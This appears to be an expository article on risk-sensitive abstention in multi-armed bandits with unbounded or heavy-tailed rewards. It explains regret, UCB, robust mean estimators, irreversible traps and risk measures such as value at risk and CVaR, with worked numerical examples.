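# Risk-sensitive abstention in bandits with unbounded rewards: when a learner should decline to act

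## Bandits, regret and the assumption that every mistake can be recovered

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. The gambler can find out what a machine pays only by playing it, and each coin spent on a poor machine could have been played on the best one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor chooses a treatment for the next patient based on how earlier patients responded. Websites now use bandit methods to place advertisements and choose page layouts.

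Standard bandit theory lets the learner try every action, on the assumption that no single trial can do too much harm. This assumption fails for a surgical robot or a self-driving car. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore studied a learner that may decline to act. On each round, the learner sees an input and then either commits, running an existing policy for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit, or abstains, for a reward of exactly 0. To see what changes when losses are unbounded, one needs to know how the standard theory works and where it relies on bounded losses.

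### Regret

Suppose a news site can show one of two headlines to each visitor, and a click is worth 1. Sixty per cent of visitors click on headline A and ten per cent on headline B, but the site's operator does not know these rates. Over ten visitors, showing A every time would earn 6 clicks on average. Showing A seven times and B three times would earn 4.5 on average. The difference, 1.5, is the regret. Regret is the reward of the best policy in hindsight minus the reward the learner obtained, summed over rounds.

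The same figure comes out another way. Call the difference between the best action's mean reward and another action's mean reward the gap of that other action; headline B has a gap of 0.5. The learner plays T rounds (T is the horizon), and its pulls of the separate actions add up to T. The best policy earns the best mean on every one of those pulls, while the learner earns the mean of whichever action it took. Subtracting one from the other, pull by pull, leaves

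expected regret = sum over actions of (gap × expected number of pulls).

Showing B three times, with a gap of 0.5 each time, gives a regret of 1.5. The formula lets us analyze regret by counting how often the learner takes each action, since a learner has low regret if it seldom takes actions with large gaps.

The calculation uses mean rewards, so a lucky click on B does not reduce regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret and prefer it because chance fluctuations of order √T would otherwise dominate the comparison. Because pseudo-regret compares means, each round adds zero or a positive amount, and good play afterwards cannot reduce the total.

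Learning theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. A learner whose regret is √T loses 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. If regret is linear, the average loss per round does not go to zero.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees an input, such as a visitor's location, before each choice. The best action may depend on the input, since headline A may suit one city and headline B another. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input. Regret compares the learner's choice on each round with the best choice for that round's input.

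### Optimism and upper confidence bounds

A site that always shows whichever headline has done better so far may settle on the wrong one after a few unlucky visitors and never correct the mistake. A crude remedy is to show each headline a fixed number of times and then stay with the winner. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that with a well-chosen number of trials this gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The trials could be divided better, because this method gives a hopeless action as many as a promising one.

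Optimism under uncertainty means judging an uncertain action by the best value that the evidence allows. Lai and Robbins introduced the standard form of it, the upper confidence bound (UCB), in 1985. In the version that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Take every action once.
2. For each action, compute an index: its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln(T²/δ)/n). Here n is the number of times the learner has taken the action, and δ is a small failure probability fixed in advance.
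3. Take the action with the highest index.
4. Update that action's average and count, and return to step 2.

An index can be high because the action has earned high rewards or because the learner has hardly tried it. With a horizon of one million visitors and δ = 0.1, the bonus is about 7.7 after one showing, 1.55 after 25 and 0.77 after 100. Suppose the site has shown A 100 times and B 25 times, and the averages match the true rates. A's index is 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 and B's is 0.1 + 1.55 = 1.65, so the site shows the next visitor headline B, despite its far worse record. This loses half a click on average, but it also lowers B's bonus a little, which helps correct the optimism that led the site to choose B.

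At any given moment, a true mean exceeds its index with probability at most about δ/T², so A's index is almost always above 0.6. B's average almost never exceeds its true mean by more than one bonus, so B's index almost never exceeds 0.1 plus two bonuses. After 8 ln(T²/δ)/gap² showings of B, here about 958, two bonuses come to less than the gap of 0.5, and B's index cannot exceed A's unless a confidence bound fails. The compulsory first trial adds one showing, and such failures add at most one more on average. B therefore gets at most 960 showings on average, so the expected regret over a million visitors is at most 480 clicks.

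With a hundred million visitors, the bound rises only to about 627, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of visitors. Even these bounds are loose. For a variant with a narrower bonus, and for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (2022) shows that expected regret divided by ln T tends to the sum of 2/gap over the inferior actions. With a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, that limit suggests a regret of about 55.

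The result still holds when gaps are small. A learner needs many pulls to detect a small gap, but each of those pulls adds little regret. Chen and colleagues split the actions by whether their gaps fall below a threshold. The actions below it add at most the threshold times T to the total regret, and the counting argument bounds the regret from the others. With the best threshold, the regret bound is 8√(AT ln(T²/δ)) for A actions, whatever the gaps between 0 and 1 are.

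A better algorithm could not avoid the trials either. Slivkins presents lower bounds showing that regret must grow at least logarithmically in T on a given problem and at least as fast as √T in the worst case, so a learner that finds out about actions only by taking them must keep taking some bad ones.

### Where the argument needs a limit on losses

Multiplying the bound on pulls by the gap gives 8 ln(T²/δ)/gap + 2 × gap. The first part is the cost of telling the actions apart, and it shrinks as the gap widens, because a terrible action is easy to recognise. The second part grows with the gap. Chen and colleagues fold it into the first by assuming that no gap exceeds 1. Without that assumption the figures for a million rounds, with δ = 0.1, look like this:

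| Gap | Expected pulls, at most | Expected regret, at most | Cost of the compulsory first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,949 | 2,395 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 960 | 480 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 241 | 241 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row the learner followed the method correctly. It tried the action once, saw that it was dreadful and probably never took it again, so the whole loss came from step 1. The original analysis also includes a loss from trying bad actions. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) quotes the 2002 theorem of Auer and colleagues for UCB1, the best-known version of the algorithm, which applies to any reward distributions between 0 and 1. Besides its logarithmic term, the bound contains a constant equal to the regret from taking every action a little more than four times.

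Proofs of this kind also rely on bounded rewards to set aside the runs in which some estimate falls outside its confidence interval. In Slivkins's version, such runs have a probability of at most 2/T². A round can lose at most 1 and a run at most T, so these runs add no more than 2/T to expected regret. If a round can lose any amount, a very improbable run may add more to expected regret than all the others combined.

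The assumption dates from the start of formal work on bandits. In Robbins's 1952 formulation, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, every reward lies between 0 and 1. Slivkins lists bounded rewards among the essential assumptions of the basic model and treats the particular range as a convenience. Bounding the rewards is harmless when they are clicks. In his medical example, which scores a treatment's effect between 0 and 1, the scale matters because it places the worst outcome a patient can suffer no more than one unit below the best.

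Strictly, the argument needs only a limit on expected losses. Chen and colleagues add normally distributed noise to means between 0 and 1, so individual rewards are unbounded but expected rewards are not. Liaw and Plaut make the same point more generally, arguing that bounded rewards, or even just bounded expected rewards, are enough to justify exploring without regard to risk.

Recovery here means only that later rounds dilute a loss in the average. They cannot cancel it, because no round contributes negative regret. A single loss of 1,000 comes to 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. But if one pull loses T, where T is the number of rounds, the average regret on that run is at least 1 per round even when every other choice is perfect. Liaw and Plaut count such a loss as irreparable, but concede that this holds only for a fixed T. Any finite loss becomes negligible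 over a long enough horizon, though that doesn't help a designer whose system will run for only a thousand rounds.

An infinite expected loss is worse, because averaging it over a longer horizon still leaves it infinite. Suppose an action loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite even though every actual loss is finite. If the alternative gives a reward of 0, a learner with any fixed positive probability of taking this action even once has infinite expected regret. UCB takes it in step 1. Robust estimation, which limits the influence of extreme observations, improves the learner's estimates but doesn't reduce the loss itself.

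### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, the learner's actions do not affect the next round, but the usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which each action affects which state comes next. Bounded rewards are then not enough to make every mistake recoverable. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give an example they call heaven and hell. The learner chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later round, the other to a state that gives 0, and the learner can never leave either state. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have expected regret below T/2, even though every reward is between 0 and 1.

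Theorists rule out such traps by assumption, most simply by assuming that the learner is reset. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, the learner acts in episodes of fixed length, each starting from a newly drawn state. If heaven and hell restarted every 100 rounds, a learner that first guessed wrong would lose at most 100 in reward and would choose correctly from the second episode on.

The alternative is to assume that every state is reachable from every other. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure this with the diameter, D. For any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. With rewards between 0 and 1, returning from a bad state loses at most about D in reward, so D limits the loss from a mistake as the limit on the gap does in a bandit, and their regret bound grows with D. A trap makes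 the diameter infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which treats a much wider class of environments, states that sublinear regret is attainable only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

The definition of regret can also hide this assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points to work that compares the learner with a reference policy only on the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a learner trapped in a permanently bad state does perfectly well from then on, because no action available there would earn more reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) concludes more generally that trial and error works only where catastrophe, a loss that later good decisions cannot make up for, is assumed to be impossible. That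 seems right for methods that learn solely by acting, but it does not rule out success for a learner with another source of knowledge, such as a mentor (a person or policy it can ask what to do) or familiarity with similar situations.

### Noise and smoothness

Once losses are no longer bounded, the analysis depends heavily on two weaker assumptions, which are easy to overinterpret.

Sub-Gaussian noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A random quantity Z with mean μ is σ-sub-Gaussian if the mean of exp(λ(Z − μ)) is at most exp(σ²λ²/2) for every real number λ. The chance that the average of n independent draws exceeds μ by ε or more is then at most exp(−nε²/(2σ²)), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.3, this bound is about 1 in 90 for 100 draws and about 1 in 66 million for 400. Any reward confined to the range from 0 to 1 qualifies with σ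 = 1/2. But the condition restricts only the scatter around the mean, so an action that always loses a billion, give or take 1, also has sub-Gaussian noise.

A reward is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. A learner can therefore use what it knows about one input to bound the reward at nearby inputs. Suppose L is 2 and committing gives a reward of 0.5 at a familiar input. At a distance of 0.1 the reward must still be at least 0.3, so committing there is safe. At a distance of 10 it might be −19.5, and at 1,000 it might be −1,999.5. The Lipschitz condition limits how quickly the reward falls with distance, but not how low it can go. In Liaw and Plaut's model, even a smooth reward can therefore produce an infinite expected loss. This happens if the reward falls steadily with distance and the average distance of the inputs is infinite.

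### The order of decisions

A designer who cannot guarantee resets, reachability or bounded losses has to settle several questions in order. The first is whether the average loss is finite, because if it is infinite, a single careless trial makes expected regret infinite. The second is what to minimise, since a low average can hide one intolerable loss. The designer then has to work out what the learner loses by declining, what it finds out by declining, and whether its own beliefs justify the refusal. The next question is whether any exploration is safe. If some is, the choice of method depends on what is available, which may be familiar inputs to stay close to, a safe baseline whose accumulated reward can offset losses from experiments, or a mentor. Testing comes last, because each method fails in its own way and the tests have to look for those failures.

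## Checking whether the average loss is finite

If an action has infinite expected loss, planning to try it even once makes expected regret infinite. A designer therefore needs to know whether every action's expected loss is finite before comparing algorithms.

### Four kinds of reward

Rewards may be bounded, like clicks, or unbounded but sub-Gaussian, like measurements with normally distributed error. Heavy-tailed rewards take extreme values more often than either. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) gives the examples of asset returns, conversion values in online advertising and packet delays in communication networks.

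A heavy-tailed reward may or may not have a finite mean. Suppose the probability of losing more than x is x^(−1.5) for every x above 1. The variance is infinite, but the mean loss is 3. If the probability is 1/x instead, the mean loss is infinite as well.

Whenever the means are finite, a learner that ignores risk can still achieve sublinear expected regret. Suppose it tries each action √T times and then stays with the one that has the best average. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches its mean as T grows, so the probability of settling on an inferior action goes to zero. An inferior action adds to the regret at most its gap times √T during the trials, and its gap times T times that probability afterwards. Both amounts go to zero when divided by T. The argument works for bounded, sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed rewards, provided the gaps stay fixed as T grows. It doesn't show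 how long the learner will need, which can be very long with heavy tails.

Some methods work without a finite mean, but they pursue a different goal. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) handles "super heavy-tailed" payoffs by assuming symmetric noise and using medians. If the noise exceeds y in absolute value with probability at most 1/y, the median of 40 draws lies within 4 of the centre with probability at least 98.7 per cent, so the learner can rank actions by their centres. But harm is rarely symmetric. The earlier action that loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on has an infinite mean loss, yet any number from 2 to 4 is a median loss. A learner that ranks actions by their medians would therefore miss the danger.

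### Why a good record cannot settle the question

No sample can establish that an action's mean loss is finite. If an action with a finite mean loss is changed so that, with probability one in a billion, its loss is instead drawn from a distribution with an infinite mean, its expected loss becomes infinite. Yet a million trials would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one draw from that distribution.

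Even when the variance is known to be finite, any method that always returns a finite confidence interval for the mean will, for some distributions, produce intervals that miss the mean almost every time. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) draws on a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage for this point.

Checking is difficult when rare outcomes account for much of the mean. In an example from Hammouda and colleagues, these outcomes make up about 1.5 per cent of the population, or an average of three observations in a sample of 200. About one such sample in twenty contains none of them and looks like a sample from a normal distribution with a different mean. The rare observations may look like outliers, but they are genuine, and removing them changes what the statistician is estimating. Hammouda and colleagues give catastrophic insurance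 claims as one example. A designer therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the mean is finite, such as a contract that caps the loss.

### Estimating a heavy-tailed mean

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) works out what a learner can achieve when such a reason exists. It assumes that, for every action, the mean of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u, where X is the reward, u is finite and 0 < ε ≤ 1. Under this moment condition of order 1+ε, a smaller ε allows a heavier tail, and u sets the scale. With ε = 1, the condition implies a finite variance. The loss whose tail falls as x^(−1.5) satisfies it for every ε below 0.5.

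The condition also limits the average loss per trial, although individual losses can still be arbitrarily large. Every mean reward must lie within u^(1/(1+ε)) of zero, so the gap between any two means is at most twice that amount.

The plain average is a poor estimate under this condition. A UCB learner uses its confidence bounds on every round, so each must have a very small probability of failure. With ε = 1, a moment bound of 1, 10,000 observations and a failure probability of one in a million, Bubeck and colleagues' guarantee for the plain average allows an error of about 17. The guarantee for a truncated average of the same observations allows an error of about 0.15. For some distributions, the plain average's error really does grow as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, so a better proof would not solve the problem. The error of a robust estimator, such as the truncated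 average, grows only as a power of ln(1/δ).

The truncated mean counts an observation as zero if its absolute value is above a threshold. For observation number t, the threshold is

(ut / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).

A lower threshold removes more noise but may bias the estimate of the mean. This bias is at most u/B^ε, where B is the threshold, so it shrinks as the threshold rises. With n observations, the estimate exceeds the true mean by more than 4u^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) with probability at most δ. The probability that it falls below the true mean by more than this amount is also at most δ.

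Another estimator, median-of-means, divides the observations into about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme observation can distort only the average of the block that contains it. Each block average misses the true mean by more than a certain margin with probability at most 1/4, and the median can miss by that much only if at least half the block averages do. Because the blocks are independent, the probability that half of them miss falls exponentially as their number grows. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) presents a matching lower bound, which means that no estimator can improve on this error by more than a constant factor across all such distributions.

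Robust UCB, the algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues, replaces UCB's average and bonus with a robust estimate and the matching error bound. With truncated means, its expected regret is at most

sum over inferior actions of [8 × (4u/gap)^(1/ε) × ln T + 5 × gap].

Regret still grows only with the logarithm of T, but small gaps become much harder to detect. If u is 1 and the gap is 0.1, the factor (1/gap)^(1/ε) is 10 for ε = 1, 100 for ε = 0.5 and 10,000 for ε = 0.25. The minimax regret, meaning the best guarantee that holds whatever the gaps are, is of order A^(ε/(1+ε)) × (uT)^(1/(1+ε)) for A actions, up to a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order for both results. Worst-case regret is about √T when the variance is finite (ε = 1), as for sub-Gaussian rewards, and its order approaches T as ε approaches 0.

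### When the learner does not know the moments

Robust UCB needs ε and u, which are hard to estimate because they describe rare events. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can match the minimax rate without them unless it makes further assumptions. If two problems have the same ε but different moment bounds, u and a larger u′, any such algorithm exceeds the rate on at least one of them by a factor of order (u′/u)^(ε/(1+ε)²) over a long enough horizon. When the variance is finite and the bounds differ 10,000-fold, that factor is of order 10. Not knowing ε increases regret by a factor of order T^(1/16) in the paper's worst pair of problems, which is about 2.4 over a million rounds.

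Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, then found the full effect of not knowing u on regret. An action that has mostly given low rewards may still have a rare, very large one, and a learner that doesn't know u cannot tell how large. It therefore has to keep trying such actions for longer, which is wasted effort on problems without hidden rewards. With finite variance, the learner's regret on a fixed problem times the square of its worst-case regret must be at least of order T². A learner whose regret grows as T^0.1 on every fixed problem must therefore have worst-case regret of at least order T^0.95.

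Their own algorithm tries the actions in turn for slightly more than A^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rounds, then stays with the action that has the highest median of means. With two actions and a million rounds, the trials take about 13,000 rounds. This version uses neither ε nor u. The table gives the power of T in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| ε | ε and u known | Only ε known | Neither known |
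|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Every entry is below 1, so regret is sublinear for each fixed ε. But Genalti and Metelli prove that, for any horizon T, some reward distribution with a finite mean has a tail heavy enough to make regret proportional to T, relative to the scale of the rewards. A designer who knows only that the mean is finite therefore can't bound how long the learner will take to learn enough.

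The difficulty arises because the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) studies a learner that sees every action's loss after each round. Its algorithm achieves the best possible rate in that setting without knowing either parameter.

A bandit learner can also recover the known-moment rates by making an assumption about the best action. Genalti and colleagues assume truncated non-positivity, which means that, for any threshold, rewards beyond it contribute zero or a negative amount to the best action's mean. Cutting off extreme rewards then cannot make the best action look worse on average, so an optimistic learner can safely trim them. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, point out that the assumption is generally hard to verify in practice.

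### Visible tails

In November 2026, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, identified the distributions for which a learner can do without the moments. Let X be the best action's reward and μ its mean. Take any set E of possible rewards, and let p be the probability that X falls outside E. Two quantities describe what a learner would miss if it saw only rewards in E:

- b_E is the mean of X − μ with every reward inside E counted as zero. It measures how much of the mean is hidden outside E.
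- v_E is (1 − p) times the variance of the rewards inside E.

The best action is visible, with constants a and q, if b_E ≤ a√(p × v_E) for every E with 0 < p ≤ q.

An event of probability p typically doesn't occur in the first 1/p or so trials. Until it does, the learner's average has a standard error of about √p times the standard deviation of the rewards in E. Visibility means the hidden part of the mean is at most a fixed multiple of this standard error, so a confidence interval based on the spread of the observed rewards can also cover what the learner hasn't yet seen. Visibility holds for symmetric distributions and for many with heavy power-law tails, including some that violate truncated non-positivity.

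The algorithm, VT-UCB, receives a, q and T, and works as follows:

1. Pull each action 2⌈16 ln T⌉ + 1 times and record the median reward as its centre.
2. Collect at least 2ℓ/q fresh observations of each action, where ℓ = ⌈24 ln T⌉.
3. For each action, discard the ℓ fresh observations farthest from the centre and average the rest.
4. Compute a width, w = √(2Vℓ/n) + 9ℓM/n. Here n is the number of fresh observations, V is the mean squared distance of the retained ones from the centre, and M is the largest of those distances.
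5. Take the action with the highest value of average + 3(1 + a)w, add the new observation and return to step 3.

If the best action is visible, the number of times VT-UCB pulls an inferior action has the same order as it would if the algorithm were given that action's moments. Expected regret is logarithmic in T even if the rewards have finite means but no finite higher moments.

When the condition fails, a learner that quickly gives up on actions that look poor can have high regret. Suppose one action loses 1 on most trials but pays 1,000 with probability 0.002, for a mean of about 1.0, and the alternative pays 0. If E contains only the reward of −1, then v_E is zero and b_E is about 2, so no value of a satisfies the condition once q is at least 0.002. Suppose also that the learner abandons any action that has lost 1 on each of its first 50 ln T trials. Over a million rounds, that limit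 is 691 trials, and the learner misses the payout with probability 0.25. When it does, it forgoes about 1 per round for the rest of the run, which alone adds about 250,000 to the expected regret. In general, the expected regret of this rule grows as T^0.9. Do and Nguyen prove that every strategy with a fixed exploration budget, a logarithmic limit of this kind on trials of inferior actions, has regret that grows as a power of T for each distribution sufficiently far outside the condition.

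The learner still has to know a and q. Do and Nguyen show that no strategy achieves logarithmic regret for all visible distributions at once. However, if a strategy gradually relaxes its values of a and q, its regret exceeds a logarithmic rate only by a factor that grows as slowly as the designer likes.

Logarithmic regret can also be very large. In one construction, an action usually gives a higher reward than the best action but has a lower mean because of rare large losses. Its mean is finite, but no higher moment is. When the gap between the two means is small, regret divided by ln T is of order e^(0.27/gap)/gap, both for VT-UCB and for the best possible strategy with logarithmic regret on such problems. Halving the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies that expression by more than a million.

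### A rare loss that has not yet appeared

The same problem occurs with a simpler action whose reward has finite variance. The action gives a reward of −1,000 with probability 0.002 and a reward of 1 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.998 − 2, or about −1.0, so a learner that can abstain for a reward of 0 should do so. After 100 trials, the probability that the learner has never seen the loss is 0.998^100, or about 0.82.

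The table shows what the learner would calculate after those trials. The truncated mean uses the correct second moment, about 2,001, with δ = 0.01. Its threshold rises from 21 at the first trial to 208 at the hundredth, so it replaces every loss of 1,000 with zero.

| Losses seen | Probability | Plain mean | Truncated mean | Median of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.164 | −9.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
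| 2 | 0.016 | −19.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

None of these figures is near −1.0. The plain mean is too high when the loss has not appeared and far too low when it has. The robust estimates are stable but have the wrong sign, even when the learner has just lost 1,000. Their guarantees still hold, because the error bound for the truncated mean is 38.4 at this point. The threshold exceeds 1,000 only from about the 2,300th trial, and new losses then count in full.

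VT-UCB does no better here on a realistic horizon. Over a million rounds, it discards the 332 observations farthest from the centre. This action takes about 166,500 trials on average to produce its 333rd loss. Until then, every retained reward is 1 and the width is zero, so the action's index is 1, while the index for abstaining is 0. Once a loss remains in the sample, the width jumps and almost certainly keeps the action's index above 0 until the end. The learner therefore abstains only during its initial trials, and its expected loss is about a million. The logarithmic regret guarantee still holds, but its constants are too large to help within a million rounds. A practical version would use smaller constants, but any rule that discards the most extreme observations will also discard the first few losses.

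With the truncated mean, a learner that has seen no loss in 100 trials has an interval of 1 ± 38.4, or −37.4 to 39.4. An optimistic learner judges the action by the upper end, and since 39.4 is better than 0, it tries again. With δ held at 0.01, the error bound takes about 147,000 trials to fall to 1, and each trial loses about 1 on average. Exploration is meant to work this way, and the average regret per round still goes to zero over a long enough horizon.

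A pessimist judges the action by the lower end of the interval, −37.4, and stops. That is the right choice here, but a pessimist with the same interval would also reject an action that always gives a reward of 1, and would miss out on 1 per round by abstaining. The 100 trials cannot distinguish the two actions. They are good evidence that the loss occurs less than 3 per cent of the time, since a more frequent loss would have had a less than 5 per cent chance of never appearing. But they provide no evidence about the size of the loss.

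Pessimism protects the learner only if its interval allows for losses it has not seen. All 100 observed rewards were 1, so an interval based on their spread would have zero width, and a pessimist using it would keep taking the action. The visibility condition does not fix this, because it restricts only hidden gains, which an optimist risks missing. This action satisfies the condition even with a = 0, because its hidden part is a loss. A pessimist would need the reverse condition, a limit on hidden losses, which this action violates.

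## Choosing what to minimise

Expected regret is a possible objective when the mean is finite, but it is not always the right one. The action that loses 1,000 with probability 0.002 and otherwise gains 1 has a mean loss of 1.002, the same as an action that loses exactly 1.002 every time. A learner that minimises expected regret treats the two alike, although only the first can lose 1,000 in a single round. A designer who cares about the difference can consider how regret varies between runs, the worst outcomes of each action, or the probability of completing the run.

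### Expected regret and the runs that go wrong

Expected regret averages over every run the learner might have, so a disastrous run counts for little if it is rare enough. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, examined such runs for algorithms that achieve the lowest possible expected regret, as T grows, on every problem in a given class. One example is Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible set of mean rewards at random on each round and takes the action that would be best under it. For essentially all continuous reward distributions in the classes studied, the regret of these algorithms exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x, for x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T.

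In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, typical regret was about 55. By the 1/x rule, the probability of a regret above 100,000 is very roughly 1 in 100,000. Such runs add only two or three to the expected regret, so minimising the expectation gives little reason to prevent them. But they add at least 100,000 to the mean of the squared regret, while typical runs add about 3,000. In general, for p above 1, the mean of the pth power of regret grows at least about as fast as T^(p−1).

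The usual cause is that the best action's first few rewards happen to be poor. The learner then ranks it below the others and seldom tries it, so the mistake takes a very long time to correct. Meanwhile, the inferior actions give their normal rewards and show no sign of a problem.

An algorithm tuned this finely is also sensitive to errors in its assumptions. Fan and Glynn consider a UCB algorithm optimised for normal rewards with a known variance. If the best action's variance is larger than assumed, expected regret can grow as a power of T, and that power approaches 1 as the error grows. Exploring more helps with both problems. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b changes the tail from about 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b), so doubling it would reduce the 1 in 100,000 chance above to about 1 in 10 billion.

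*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends upper bounds on these probabilities to bounded rewards and to heavy-tailed rewards with a known moment bound. It also shows that neither class meets the condition behind the 1/x rule, so the tail may be lighter for these rewards.

If a learner explores more by a constant factor, its probability of regret proportional to T still falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that this is unavoidable for any algorithm whose expected regret is logarithmic on each fixed problem. The probability can fall much faster for an algorithm that aims only for worst-case regret of about √T. Their algorithm of this kind explores more than UCB at the start and less near the end, and its probability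 of such regret falls exponentially in √T.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, then worked out the whole trade-off. If a designer knows the number of rounds, T, and accepts regret of order T^β on each fixed problem, the probability of a much larger regret can fall as fast as exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds with β = 1/4, T^β is about 32, compared with about 14 for ln T, and exp(−32) is less than 1 in 50 trillion. If the designer does not know T, the exponent depends on the size of the regret, x, and the probability falls only as exp(−x^β), which for the same β and a regret of 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

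Both papers assume sub-Gaussian noise and mean rewards between 0 and 1. A large regret therefore consists of many poor choices, and regret can be heavy-tailed even when rewards are not. The guarantees limit how often a learner keeps choosing badly, but they do not protect against an action that does immense damage the first time the learner tries it.

### Scoring an action by more than its mean

A second approach replaces each action's mean reward with a number that reflects risk. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) defines the main candidates.

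Mean-variance is γ times the mean reward, minus the variance, so a larger γ puts more weight on reward. It suits a traveller with an important meeting, who may prefer a slightly slower route with predictable travel times. But variance increases with good surprises as well as bad ones. An action that gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. With γ = 1 its score is −20, so a learner that can abstain for a reward of 0 would do so, even though the action never gives less than that.

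A mean-variance objective also requires a finite variance, and the proofs often require more. *Softmax gradient policy for variance minimization and risk-averse multi armed bandits* (Turinici, 2026) gives an algorithm that draws two rewards from the chosen action and estimates its variance as half their squared difference. The proof that the algorithm finds the least variable action assumes bounded rewards. Turinici points out that truncating unbounded rewards at a high enough level leaves the best action unchanged, but concedes that this may be fragile where large values matter. A designer would also have to know what level is high enough.

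Value at risk is a percentile of the loss. The 99 per cent value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 99 per cent. It exists for every distribution, because it does not depend on how large the worst 1 per cent of losses are. The action that loses 1,000 with probability 0.002 has a 99 per cent value at risk of −1, which means a gain of 1.

Value at risk can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.8 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Each has a 99 per cent value at risk of 0. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6 per cent, so the two together have a 99 per cent value at risk of 100.

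Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. For the action that can lose 1,000, a fifth of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are losses of 1,000 and the rest are gains of 1, so the 99 per cent CVaR is 199.2. CVaR never penalises diversification, and it reflects both the size and the frequency of extreme losses. *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) suggests using it in drug trials, where the drug with the best average result may cure most patients and kill a few.

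Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, so that the probability of losing more than x is x^(−a) for every x above 1, where a is the tail index. The 99 per cent value at risk is 100^(1/a). The mean and the CVaR are finite only if a is above 1. The mean is then a/(a − 1), and the CVaR is the value at risk multiplied by the same factor.

| Tail index a | Mean loss | Variance | 99% value at risk | 99% CVaR |
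|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 1.1 | 11 | infinite | 65.8 | 724 |
| 0.8 | infinite | undefined | 316 | infinite |

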